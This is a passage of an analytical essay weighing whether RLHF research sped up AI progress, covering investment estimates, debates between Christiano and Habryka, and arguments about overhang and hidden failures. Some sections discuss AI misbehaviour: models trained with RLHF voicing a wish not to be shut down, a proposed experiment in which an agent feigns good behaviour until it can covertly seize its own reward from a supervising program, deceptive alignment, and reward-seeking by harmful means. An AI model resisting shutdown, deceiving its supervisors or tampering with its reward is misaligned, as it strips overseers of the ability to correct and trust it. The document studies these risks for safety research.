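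Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that the chatbot ran on GPT-4 but did not say how it or OpenAI had fine-tuned the model, which left Gwern's guess unconfirmed. Even if the guess was right, Schulman's later account gives some reason to doubt Habryka's inference. Schulman told Patel that the first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4, which came out of OpenAI's reinforcement learning work on instruction-following, also gave "pretty unhinged outputs" at times. If so, a version of GPT-4 could behave like Sydney even with RLHF, and Sydney's behaviour is weak evidence about whether RLHF was missing.

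Microsoft also limited the length of conversations rather than withdrawing the chatbot. So even very public failures did not keep a product off the market, at least for a company keen to compete with Google.

Christiano therefore has the stronger argument about average quality. RLHF clearly improved on OpenAI's own supervised training, but better examples and several rounds of correction could probably have closed most of the gap. Habryka's argument about rare failures is harder to dismiss, because none of these experiments measured such failures well. But that argument isn't enough to support his claim that RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would leave at most half for the free chat interface and the better base model combined.

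### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or draw them out?

Zhou and colleagues proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis to explain LIMA's success. They suggested that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that alignment training teaches it which style or format to use with people. If this is right, RLHF makes a model easier to use without adding much to its general capabilities, which would explain GPT-4's unchanged exam scores.

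The penalty for drift in RLHF gives some mathematical support to the idea. If training found the best possible balance between score and penalty, the new model's probability p of giving a response would be

p = q × exp(r/β) / Z

where q is the starting model's probability, r the score, β the weight of the penalty, and Z a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal result is therefore the starting model with its responses reweighted. A response that had no chance before still has none.

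But reweighting can change a great deal. Take an invented case in which β is 0.2 and a brilliant answer scores two points higher than every other answer. Its weight relative to the others grows by exp(10), or about 22,000 times. If the starting model wrote this answer once in 100,000 attempts, the new model writes it about 18% of the time. A researcher could say that the ability was there all along, but a user would reasonably think it was new. (Real training doesn't reach this ideal solution, and what a model learns on one prompt can affect its behaviour on others.)

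More recent research has studied the same question in models that reason at length before answering. Developers train these models partly by rewarding answers that a program can verify, such as by checking whether a mathematics answer is correct or code passes its tests. This reinforcement learning doesn't use human preferences, so the results apply to RLHF only by analogy.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their trained versions, giving each model many attempts at each problem and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them when the number of attempts was large, often in the hundreds. The researchers concluded that training had made the models better at finding solutions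 they could already reach, and had often narrowed the range of problems they could solve at all.

For example, suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. It solves about 2 of them with one attempt each, but about 99 with 256 attempts each. Now suppose a trained model always solves 70 of the problems and never solves the other 30. It solves 70 however many attempts it gets, so it is far ahead of the base model with one attempt per problem and far behind with 256.

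One objection is that a base model given hundreds of attempts may sometimes reach the right answer by bad reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used another AI model to check the reasoning, and counted an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, the trained model kept its lead over the base model on competition mathematics, even with many attempts.

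Another objection is that the training was too short. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao et al., 2025) trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. It reported that the trained model solved some problems that the base model failed to solve no matter how many attempts it had.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and colleagues (2025) offered a way to reconcile these findings. They trained small models from scratch on artificial problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Reinforcement learning extended what the models could do when pre-training had left room for improvement and the new problems were just beyond what they could reliably solve, but not when the problems were already easy or far too hard.

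The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably too strong as a claim about all reinforcement learning, though it fits the RLHF of 2022 and 2023 fairly well. That fit is a partial response to the charge that RLHF raised general capabilities in Hendrycks and Mazeika's narrow sense. It is a much weaker response to the charge that RLHF made AI more useful and attracted investment, because a chatbot customer usually wants one good answer and will not read through 256 attempts.

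## By how much did it bring forward more powerful AI?

Early in 2023, in the same comment thread, Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and that these effects amounted to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least $5 billion. Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but later said he was probably happy to agree with it. By then the two were arguing about how many weeks sooner that investment would bring more powerful AI.

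### From dollars to weeks

Part of the disagreement was a misunderstanding. Christiano doubted that ChatGPT's reception had raised even OpenAI's valuation by $10 billion, let alone investment in the company. Habryka meant investment across the whole industry, and expected most of the increase to come from Google's internal budgets and from other AI companies. When Christiano asked how large total AI investment was, Habryka guessed $200–500 billion for 2023, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside firms such as Google and Microsoft. On those figures, ChatGPT had increased investment by 2–5%.

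Another participant thought the total was too high. If four big technology companies each invested $50 billion, paid an average salary of $300,000 and spent two dollars on equipment for every dollar of salary, each would employ about 55,000 people on AI, out of a total staff of perhaps 100,000 to 200,000. This participant guessed $50 billion for the big companies combined. With Habryka's $100 billion for new companies, the total would be $150 billion and ChatGPT's share would be nearly 7%.

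Christiano estimated that an increase of 2–5% could bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do) by one to two weeks. If the increase lasted only a year, he put the effect at less than a week. He said the effect depended on how fast investment was already growing, how quickly returns diminish and how heavily progress depends on skilled people.

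A lasting increase in investment means the industry reaches each later level of spending sooner, and the growth rate determines how much sooner. If investment doubles every year, a 2% increase brings each level forward by about a week and a half, and a 5% increase by nearly four weeks. If investment grows by only 20% a year, the same increases bring each level forward by about 6 and 14 weeks. AI itself would come forward by less than the spending, because progress also depends on things other than money. Christiano's one to two weeks is therefore a reasonable figure if the industry is growing fast, but low if it is growing slowly.

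His estimate for the whole release was somewhat higher, since he thought ChatGPT had sped up AI in other ways too. He expected AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

Habryka's estimate was 8–16 weeks. Most of the difference from Christiano's one to two weeks comes from how much of the money he thought would go to AGI research. He had usually assumed that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up AGI about a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research, though he was very unsure of the ratio. He expected a good part of ChatGPT's $10 billion to go to AGI research, so he assumed it would speed up AGI three to five times as much as the same amount of ordinary AI investment. Multiplying Christiano's estimate by three to five gives 3–10 weeks.

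This calculation assumes that the increase lasts. Habryka thought it probably would, because extra investment now would lead to more investment later. Applying the same multiplier to Christiano's figure for a single year gives less than three to five weeks.

Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to competition between companies. He did not say how small or how huge, but a modest chance is enough to close the remaining gap. For example, a one-in-ten chance that the release brought AGI forward by a year adds about five weeks to the average speed-up. Adding the 3–10 weeks from investment gives 8–15 weeks, almost exactly Habryka's range. About half of his estimate could come from an event that he thought unlikely, and that half could not be tested using investment figures from an ordinary year.

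If RLHF deserves half the credit, its share is 4–8 weeks on Habryka's estimate and half a week to two weeks on Christiano's. Christiano did not accept that RLHF deserved half, so his own figure would be lower. After reports in February 2023 that ChatGPT was the fastest-growing consumer product in history, Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by 50%, but he didn't say whether he meant the dollars or the weeks. If he meant the weeks, his full estimate, before halving it for RLHF's share, would rise from 8–16 weeks to 12–24.

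### Can so many things each be worth $10 billion?

Before he and Habryka agreed on what they were measuring, Christiano objected more generally that AI investment also depended on OpenAI's existence, decisions by Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest, the surprising effectiveness of transformers and much else. If each of these mattered as much as Habryka's reasoning implied, he argued, their effects would add up to far more than all the variation in AI investment.

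Habryka tried to show that his $10 billion figure was plausible given the total. He guessed that AI investment varies by about 50% from year to year, and that products such as ChatGPT account for half of this variation. Products would then account for $50–125 billion, and $10 billion would be 8–20% of that. He thought this was about right for the biggest AI product in years. Even 40% would not have seemed crazy to him, because a few products tend to have most of the impact.

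Both men added up the sizes of effects when they should have added up variances. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the variances of independent causes add up to the total variance. Suppose AI investment has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of $100 billion. A hundred independent events, each equally likely to raise or lower investment by $10 billion, would produce all of that variation, because 100 × 10² = 100². The sizes of their effects add up to $1 trillion, but most of the effects cancel out.

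Christiano apparently offered the correction himself, in defence of Habryka's original estimate. If total investment is $200 billion with a standard deviation of $100 billion, and products account for half the variance, then an event worth $10 billion makes up only 2% of the products' share, rather than 20%. A $10 billion effect is therefore easily compatible with these figures, although they are no evidence that ChatGPT had one.

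Counterfactual effects can also add up to more than the total when several causes are all necessary. Another participant gave the example of two people who found a successful company that neither would have founded alone. Each has a counterfactual impact equal to the company's whole value, so their impacts add up to twice that value. Similarly, some of the investment after ChatGPT may have needed both the early RLHF research and a Google leadership inclined to respond, in which case all of that investment could be attributed to each.

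A cause can have a small counterfactual effect because another cause would have been enough without it. If two companies would have released popular chatbots in the same week, removing either release changes almost nothing, even though the chatbots together changed a great deal. A small counterfactual effect for RLHF is therefore compatible with a large effect for chatbots.

### The share that belongs to safety researchers

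Christiano later added a footnote to his post with what he called a wild guess about his own influence. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, but not the top 10. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. These two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. They cover one person's contribution, including work other than RLHF, so they cannot be compared directly with the estimate of 1–4 weeks for the whole ChatGPT release.

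In another LessWrong discussion, Christiano roughly estimated how much safety research as a whole speeds up AI progress. He supposed that 10% of AI researchers work on safety and ignore capability externalities. He thought that even adding 10% more people to the effort to build more capable systems would speed it up by only about 3%, because researchers duplicate one another's work and progress also depends on computing power. Safety researchers are not trying to speed anything up, so he put their accidental contribution at less than 1%, which over ten years is less than about five weeks.

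This is an average, and Christiano said that the facts of a particular case should override it. RLHF may be such a case. One participant replied that some of the most valuable ideas in AI come from people concerned about safety, and cited Christiano's early work on human feedback as a prime example. A critic in the thread about his post argued that counting researchers understates the safety researchers' share, because most machine learning researchers are not trying to build AGI.

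Christiano thought that clever ideas mattered less than spending money on larger models. To the extent that people concerned about safety had accelerated AI, he thought they had mostly done so by spending this money sooner than others would have, especially on GPT-3. Habryka similarly guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased AI investment more than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT. Any effect of GPT-3 is separate from the side effects of RLHF.

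Hendrycks took a much more serious view of RLHF in the same discussion. He wrote that an alignment team's work on InstructGPT had been instrumental in ChatGPT arriving far earlier than it otherwise would have, and that this was making Google more competitive and sending many billions of dollars into efforts to build AGI. The InstructGPT work did contribute to ChatGPT, but Hendrycks did not say how much earlier he meant. That depends on how soon someone else would have released a comparable chatbot.

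### Would someone else have done it?

Christiano had always expected other people to develop RLHF sooner or later. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argued that it became more certain others would develop it as the method became more useful. He thought Schulman's team would have developed RLHF or something equally good without him, since Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had become interested in language models because of GPT-3, not RLHF.

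Habryka did not find this convincing. He thought Schulman, who also cared about safety, might not have worked on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. He wanted to see an RLHF team with no links to Christiano or his colleagues. He said that in the year and a half before ChatGPT, Anthropic was the only laboratory focused on capabilities that had set up its own RLHF system, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind is not an independent example either, because it had worked with OpenAI on the 2017 experiments.

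Another possible explanation for the lack of rivals is that other companies didn't yet need RLHF. Christiano said his team was doing the work "before it was a big deal commercially", and that others would have done it when it mattered. If they hadn't, he thought the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well. Google's LaMDA, which was a working chatbot without RLHF in early 2022, provides some support.

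In October 2025 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot "a few months down the line", according to NDTV. He added that the chatbot still had many problems when ChatGPT came out. On a later podcast he mentioned a delay of around nine months, according to The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai says Google built chatbot tech before ChatGPT but delayed launch*. Pichai has an obvious reason to make the gap sound small, since his company came second. Still, Google had the researchers, the money and a prototype, so a delay of several years seems unlikely.

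One critic thought that Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". He argued that by the critic's logic, scaling up language models would also make no difference, since someone would eventually have done it for other reasons. He thought that most work in science and engineering mainly brings things forward.

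This reply applies to the harm as well as the benefit. Christiano valued early RLHF because it let researchers move on to harder problems sooner, but it also gave companies a useful method sooner. Habryka remembered that before ChatGPT, people defended RLHF by saying both that nobody else was likely to do the work and that it would not matter much commercially. He wasn't sure he remembered Christiano's position correctly, and Christiano said he had never thought RLHF would not happen.

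Christiano suggested asking how much investment was brought forward, and by how long. Suppose ChatGPT raised AI investment by $10 billion a year, but another chatbot would have had the same effect six months later. Then the release added $5 billion in total, rather than $10 billion every year from then on.

The length of the wait also limits how many weeks the release could have been worth. Christiano thought that without ChatGPT, people would probably have noticed the progress in language models when OpenAI released GPT-4. That happened in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If he was right, the release brought the public's reaction forward by 15 weeks, and Habryka's 8–16 weeks would require each week of earlier excitement to bring AGI forward by between half a week and a full week. That seems too much, since research was already continuing without the excitement. With a wait of nine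 months, each week would need to bring AGI forward by only 0.2 to 0.4 weeks, which is easier to believe. (The limit does not hold if being first changed the competition permanently, which was the unlikely case Habryka had in mind.)

### What Google and Microsoft did

Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times in December 2022 that Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups at Google to respond to the threat from ChatGPT. They cited a memo and an audio recording, which are better evidence that ChatGPT caused the change than timing alone. When Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, Google responded the same month with a demonstration of Bard. Fortune (2023) reported that the demonstration contained a mistake about a space telescope and that shares in Google's parent company fell sharply.

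By contrast, the evidence suggests that Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI, announced in January 2023, was not a direct result of ChatGPT. The amount happens to match Habryka's figure, but Microsoft was already preparing to invest that much in April 2022, according to GeekWire's account of an email that lawyers presented when Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in court in 2026. Negotiations began that summer, while OpenAI was still building ChatGPT. Fortune reported in January 2023 that documents sent to investors gave the end of 2022 as the target for completing the deal.

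Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, after its chief technology officer became "very, very worried" about how far the company had fallen behind Google in training models. In 2021 it agreed to invest up to $2 billion more. ChatGPT therefore did not prompt Microsoft's interest in OpenAI, though it may have improved the terms of the 2023 deal or made it more certain.

RLHF could still have contributed to the deal before ChatGPT existed. According to court documents found by GeekWire, Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, testified that chief executive Sam Altman had told staff they needed to reach $100 million in revenue to justify Microsoft's next investment. Customers were using OpenAI's instruction-following models at the time, so RLHF presumably helped bring in some of OpenAI's revenue. Nobody has shown how much, or whether Microsoft would have refused to invest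 if OpenAI had missed the target.

Habryka worried less about the money than about the number of competitors. He considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the labs then leading the race to AGI, and feared that regulation would be harder to pass once both companies were committed to AI. Another participant replied that big companies sometimes welcome regulation because they can afford costs that smaller rivals can't.

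The competition continued. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, the same phrase people had used for Google's emergency in 2022, because Google's Gemini models were gaining ground. Fortune (2025) reported that dozens of leading OpenAI researchers had by then left for Meta's new AI laboratory and for Thinking Machines, which Murati had founded.

### Investment after ChatGPT

The most direct figures show no immediate boom in corporate AI investment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* tracks this investment worldwide, including private funding, share offerings, minority stakes and takeovers.

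| Year | Corporate AI investment (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 360.7 |
| 2022 | 253.3 |
| 2023 | 201.0 |
| 2024 | 253.0 |
| 2025 | 581.7 |

Investment fell by about a fifth in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT, and only returned to its 2022 level in 2024. This does not refute Habryka, because investment might have fallen further without ChatGPT. His total was also broader, since it included what companies such as Google spend on their own AI work, while the HAI figures count deals. Some of those deals are takeovers, which partly just change who owns a company, so not all of the money in the table paid for new research.

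Much of the growth came through large technology companies' own capital spending, which goes largely to data centres. Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022* gives an estimated total for the biggest cloud companies of $158 billion in 2022 and about $411 billion in 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that by late October 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend $720–740 billion between them that year. They had spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone. These totals are only roughly comparable because the companies define capital spending differently and some of it has nothing to do with AI.

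Habryka's $10 billion is less than 1.5% of what four companies expected to spend in 2026. Annual spending rose by more than $550 billion between 2022 and 2026, so ChatGPT would account for $10 billion a year if it caused only about 2% of the increase.

The data-centre boom came after ChatGPT, but that doesn't show that ChatGPT caused it. The boom also followed GPT-4, better chips and several later generations of more capable models. Companies might have built many of the same data centres if the first popular chatbot had come from Google in 2023. Companies' statements about their plans can also mislead. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) used ChatGPT's release to study Chinese companies and found that, relative to other firms in the same industries, the affected firms talked more about AI afterwards but cut their substantive investment in it.

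The later figures are more useful for checking how Christiano and Habryka converted extra spending into time. Capital spending by five large technology companies has grown by about 70% a year since GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*. At that rate, a lasting increase of 2–5% brings spending forward by about two to five weeks, and AI by somewhat less. That result is close to Christiano's estimate for the whole release, but it leaves out Habryka's multiplier for money aimed directly at AGI.

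The calculation also assumes that ChatGPT raised the level of investment once and did not change its growth rate. If the rivalry ChatGPT started made spending grow by 70% a year instead of 60%, then after three years spending would be about 20 weeks ahead of where it would have been at 60%. Such an effect would support Habryka's higher numbers, but the spending figures cannot show how fast investment would have grown without ChatGPT.

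## How do the researchers involved defend the work, and what do they concede?

Whether a few weeks of acceleration would be justified depends on how much safer the research made powerful AI. Christiano argued in January 2023 that RLHF had been worth it, making his main case in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He was defending work he had done at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, and by then ran the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. He conceded more in the comments under that post, and still more in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel that October.

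### Solving the basic problem first

Christiano thought it was hard to make progress on the more difficult alignment problems before someone had implemented the basic solution. A researcher in 2017 who wanted to study AI systems that deceive the people rating them would have had to argue that RLHF, which nobody had yet applied to a language model, would one day fail in a way nobody had seen. Most audiences would have found this unconvincing, especially while existing systems had plenty of ordinary faults unrelated to deception.

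Debate and recursive reward modelling both build on RLHF. In recursive reward modelling, AI systems trained on feedback help people evaluate the next, more capable systems. Christiano considered both methods plausible ways to align systems slightly more capable than humans.

He also thought RLHF helped researchers choose what to work on. A lot of earlier alignment research was necessary only if RLHF needed an impractical amount of feedback. Once it proved to need much less, researchers could study the ways RLHF fails even with enough feedback. He saw some value in influencing the industry too. Companies were going to find some way of controlling their models, and he thought a method with an adjustable reward was better than a collection of improvised fixes.

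Christiano himself made the most damaging reply, in the comments. He said the argument he found most compelling was that most of the follow-up work had not gone well with GPT-3 and seemed to have started working only later. He had expected debate, and methods that break a question into parts, to become interesting with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he "was off by about 2 orders of magnitude".

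Outsiders estimate that Curie had about 7 billion parameters. If Christiano meant parameters, the methods needed a model with about 700 billion, four times as many as GPT-3. If he meant computing power, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on ten times more text than Curie would be enough, because the computation needed for training grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text. By either measure, OpenAI had nothing large enough in 2020.

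Christiano accepted the implication that alignment researchers could have waited for other people to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on approaches that suited smaller models. He told Patel that his own contribution was "mostly a case of acceleration". But developing RLHF earlier was valuable mainly if it let the harder research start sooner, and for debate and amplification it mostly did not. The early work may still have saved some time once larger models existed, because the tools and a few experienced people were ready, but that is a much smaller benefit than he had hoped for.

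### Learning by building

This concession does less to weaken another of Christiano's arguments. He thought it was very uncertain how RLHF would eventually fail, and that people in AI safety were taking weak arguments too seriously. He argued that researchers could learn more by building the system and studying it.

The "smart copier" of 2019 is a good example. The experiment showed Irving's team how labellers' shortcuts affect a model, which they had not set out to study. The discussion under Christiano's post contains another example. An Anthropic paper had reported that models trained with RLHF expressed a desire not to be shut down, and some people took this as a sign that RLHF makes deception more likely. A participant pointed out that the paper had found much the same behaviour in sufficiently large base models. Christiano did not think the result was much evidence about deception in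 either case, and the disagreement remained, but it was now about measurements that anyone could repeat.

Christiano was particularly keen to produce dangerous failures on purpose in systems too weak to do harm. The failure that worried him most was the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to overcome the people or programs supervising it. One participant described a possible experiment in which an agent gets its reward from another program in its environment. That program punishes anything that looks like an attempt to tamper with it, but it has a limited ability to search. The agent scores well honestly until it understands its environment well enough to plan an attack the program will not detect, and then it takes control of its own reward.

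Christiano thought that if researchers saw this happen after a long record of good behaviour, most of them would accept that a stronger AI might do the same to a stronger supervisor. They would also have an example on which to test ways to detect and prevent it.

A critic compared this to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He thought people with such plans usually underestimate what can go wrong, and that a failure in a weak system might be evidence about the wrong kind of danger. The participant who described the experiment said that a demonstration is most informative if the weak system gets its abilities the same way a future dangerous one would, but that building such a system advances capabilities. If its abilities have a different source, the lessons may not carry over.

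Christiano replied that researchers mainly need to reproduce the motive, by giving a weak system the same reason to turn on its supervisor as a powerful one would have. This does not require new abilities. He expected developers to keep training AI in broadly the same way, so he thought many of the lessons would carry over. He conceded that some other experiments are risky, such as fine-tuning a model to see how close it is to dangerous capabilities. He wanted the risks of those experiments weighed against their benefits, and thought outside oversight was reasonable.

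This is a good defence of demonstrations, because a toy system that cheats its supervisor attracts no customers. It is only a partial defence of RLHF as OpenAI developed it. Most of the commercial side effect came from making the method reliable enough for production, which went well beyond what researchers needed to observe its failures.

### Would alignment researchers have forgotten how to build things?

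Christiano also valued the engineering experience. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, often dismisses alignment plans as too complicated to work in practice. Christiano thought this judgement had little basis in experience of getting things to work. He argued that some of the plans Yudkowsky rejected were not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the human raters, and that engineers can build complicated systems in small steps. If alignment researchers avoided every problem whose solution would make AI useful, they might do no engineering at all, and then be unable to carry out their own proposals when it mattered.

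In October he made a more modest claim, telling Patel that RLHF was very simple compared with many ideas and so was not a hard test of whether theory can become practice. He was glad of the experience and thought it had made him better informed about machine learning, but he did not think it had given him deep expertise in turning theory into practice.

Alignment researchers also had choices other than useful engineering and no engineering. In 2017, Christiano considered an experiment with feedback from a program, which would have taught his team a good deal about training on limited feedback. He suggested that researchers could have spent the waiting time on methods for smaller models, which assumes that there was such work to do. Anthropic showed that a company could build a chat assistant for research without immediately selling it.

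Engineering experience also spreads beyond alignment. Some of the people who learned to train models on human judgement for the summarisation project then used that knowledge to improve OpenAI's commercial models. The argument is therefore weaker for this project than for alignment research in general, which does need engineers.

### The overhang argument

Christiano thought that avoiding RLHF would have delayed people's reaction to language models while the models kept improving. The public would have underestimated AI for longer and then noticed its progress all at once. In October he described this as a backlog. If ChatGPT had not drawn wide attention, GPT-4 might have, or perhaps its successor. Each delay would leave less time between when people started paying attention and the arrival of AI that could kill them.

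He made a similar argument about money. He preferred that the training run that produces transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of an industrial revolution, cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion. If companies could raise at most $100 billion for a single run, they could suddenly increase the scale by a factor of 10 from $10 billion, but by a factor of 100 from $1 billion, perhaps just when AI was becoming dangerous.

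Both arguments drew on Christiano's belief that the great majority of effective safety research would come when researchers could study systems close to posing a real threat. If so, time gained early would be worth less than time lost later. In January he estimated that these effects would "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing AI by avoiding RLHF.

In October he gave Patel rough numbers. If AI development slowed by a year now, he guessed that about half a year of the delay would disappear later, or maybe two-thirds of a year, because people would pick up the easy improvements faster afterwards. The net value of a delay, measured in months at present, is then roughly

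D × (1 − c × v)

where D is the length of the delay, c is the share that disappears later, and v is how much a later month is worth compared with a present one. With D at 12 months and c at one half, the delay is worthwhile unless a later month is worth more than twice as much as a present one. With c at two-thirds, the break-even point is 1.5. So Christiano's estimate of the overhang does not settle the matter without an estimate of v.

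He changed his mind about v between the two dates, or at least gave it a different weight. By October, governments were discussing AI policy and the world was preparing much faster than before ChatGPT, so present time had become more valuable. He now said that slower development was quite good on balance, and that moving faster was "net negative" even after allowing for what would be lost later. He thought a ten-year pause would be good even with no alignment research, because people could use the time to debate and set up rules and institutions. Such a pause would have been much less useful two years earlier.

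Christiano still defended the early work. In the footnote he added to his post, he pointed out that people were doing little to reduce AI risk in 2018, so losing a week then did little harm. That is reasonable if everything afterwards, including the public reaction, happened a week sooner. It does not excuse speeding things up in 2023, and he did not claim that it did. He guessed that the attention ChatGPT drew to AI had done more harm, through acceleration, than good, but he was not sure, and he was glad that the policy discussions had not started a year later.

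The argument about money has a further weakness, which Christiano partly recognised. He told Patel that a pause would be harmful if companies kept making chips and building data centres, because the unused computing power would pile up. But he thought that in practice Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, could not keep expanding without demand. By the same reasoning, if the absence of early RLHF had delayed popular chatbots, companies would have had less reason to buy chips, and there would have been less spare computing power for a sudden jump. The limit on what companies can raise also grows when products earn money and investors expect more, so higher spending now may increase that limit instead of using it up.

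The argument about public surprise holds up better, because models can improve for years without most people noticing, as they did between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Schulman, who was still at OpenAI when he spoke to Patel in 2024, had a similar worry. He hoped companies would not have to lock down their systems together and then release them, because this would lead to a "big buildup in potential energy". He wanted small releases that each improved safety in step with capability, and the option of slowing down if things started to look scary. His argument supports gradual progress, but it doesn't show that progress should start as soon as possible, since small steps can also begin later.

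### Slowing AI by keeping it unhelpful

Christiano also argued, more intuitively, that it was unwise to try to delay AI by avoiding work that makes it better at doing what people want. He compared this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that paying taxes stays painful and the public opposes new ones. That might work for someone whose only aim was lower taxes, but it would probably increase the harm taxes do to society. He added that RLHF did not seem to increase the abilities most directly relevant to risk, and affected the pace of AI only by making it more useful.

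The comparison to lobbying against a better tax code is fair to someone who wants to sabotage AI products, but most critics of RLHF were asking only that people who cared about safety work on something else and leave product improvement to companies that would pay for it anyway.

In October Christiano was more willing to treat alignment as part of what makes AI a working technology. He described AI as a combination of various capabilities and the ability to get a system to do what its user wants. If alignment were bad enough, he said, people would just not build AI systems. In his view, anyone who improves alignment therefore reduces one kind of harm but contributes to all the others. He worried, for example, that an authoritarian government, which now needs the cooperation of a great many people, might not need it if it had obedient AI.

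He still thought alignment research was the wrong thing to give up first. Unreliable AI does give society some buffer against misuse, but he called this "one of the most expensive ways to maintain that buffer". He thought it would be better to limit computing power or not build the most powerful models. He also thought alignment work would significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover before it sped up AI by as much as a year. But he accepted that someone who considered AI harmful on balance, even apart from takeover, could easily conclude that alignment research was harmful too.

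Patel did not see how, if slowing AI is good because it gives people more time for alignment, it could make sense to avoid alignment work in order to slow AI. Christiano agreed that it would not make sense if time for alignment were the only reason to go slowly. He thought alignment work could do more harm than good only because other preparations, such as new policies, also need time.

That is true of alignment research as a whole, but not of every project. Suppose a project achieves as much as the whole field normally does in one week, but brings dangerous AI three weeks closer. Even someone who cares only about alignment would then count it as a net loss of two weeks of the field's work. Whether RLHF was such a project depends on how much it contributes to making powerful AI safe.

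### Does RLHF hide the problems it cannot solve?

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano conceded that if the whole approach of training AI on human evaluations were impractical, that would be a pretty powerful argument against RLHF, largely because most of its benefits would not be real. In that case, there would be very little benefit to weigh against even a small acceleration of AI progress.

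RLHF removes the faults that evaluators notice. Faults they overlook remain, and training can encourage them if they make the output look better. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes in every 1,000 answers, and evaluators can spot 80 of them. If training removes all 80, 20 remain, but the evaluators now see none, and their employer may conclude that the job is finished. If no person can check a system's work, the overlooked mistakes might include the most dangerous ones.

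Christiano replied that researchers can still find the problems RLHF hides by training models without it, or by having deliberately weak supervisors give the feedback and stronger ones check the results. In the invented example, an expert who could spot all 100 mistakes would find the 20 that the labellers missed. Christiano thought RLHF made it easier to create realistic examples of what researchers need to study, a model that misleads its supervisor.

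He did not accept that RLHF gives companies a false sense of security they would otherwise lack. He argued that a company that ran into a fault RLHF could fix would adopt RLHF then, or use a cruder remedy. He thought it far too optimistic to expect superficial faults to force anyone to look for a deeper solution. Microsoft's response to Sydney supports his view, since the company only shortened conversations.

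His answer is less complete for people outside the companies. For example, RLHF made GPT-4's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy. OpenAI could still examine the base model, but its customers generally could not.

Some participants in the discussion also thought RLHF was less safe than the alternatives. They preferred a base model steered by a well-chosen prompt, arguing that a model that only predicts text has no goals of its own that could conflict with its users' goals. Christiano found this argument vague. He said that most of the changes they disliked also appear after supervised fine-tuning, and that a prompt that makes a base model useful may bring the same dangers. He guessed that RLHF was probably no more dangerous than imitation in an equally useful model, but he called the question complicated. He conceded that imitation has one simple advantage, which is that a model that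 imitates people will not deliberately do what they would not do, whereas RLHF may produce "very creative ways to get reward", some of which may be harmful.

The RLHF researchers did not expect the method to be enough for systems whose behaviour humans cannot judge. In 2023, Leike told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that "we fundamentally don't think that RLHF will scale". OpenAI had just made him co-lead of a new team for aligning much more capable systems. Christiano and Irving had meant RLHF as a first step from the start. The disagreement is about whether anyone can build a sufficient method on top of it.

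Christiano gave several reasons for thinking so. He argued that almost all the arguments for failure apply only after AI passes human level, and nobody knows how far after. RLHF and its extensions might therefore be good enough for modestly superhuman systems, and those systems could help with the remaining problems. He also considered it an open question whether simple precautions would prevent deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training in order to pursue other aims later. He thought existing arguments made deceptive alignment plausible but did not justify a probability of 90% rather than 50%. He was also not persuaded that fundamental improvements to RLHF were out of reach.

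The value of the research depends heavily on whether deceptive alignment has a 50% or a 90% chance of defeating it. Suppose that work based on RLHF would reduce the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point if deceptive alignment did not defeat it, and by nothing if it did. Someone who puts the chance of defeat at 50% expects a reduction of half a point, while someone who puts it at 90% expects a tenth of a point. The second person expects only a fifth of the benefit, and so may object to an acceleration that Christiano considers acceptable.

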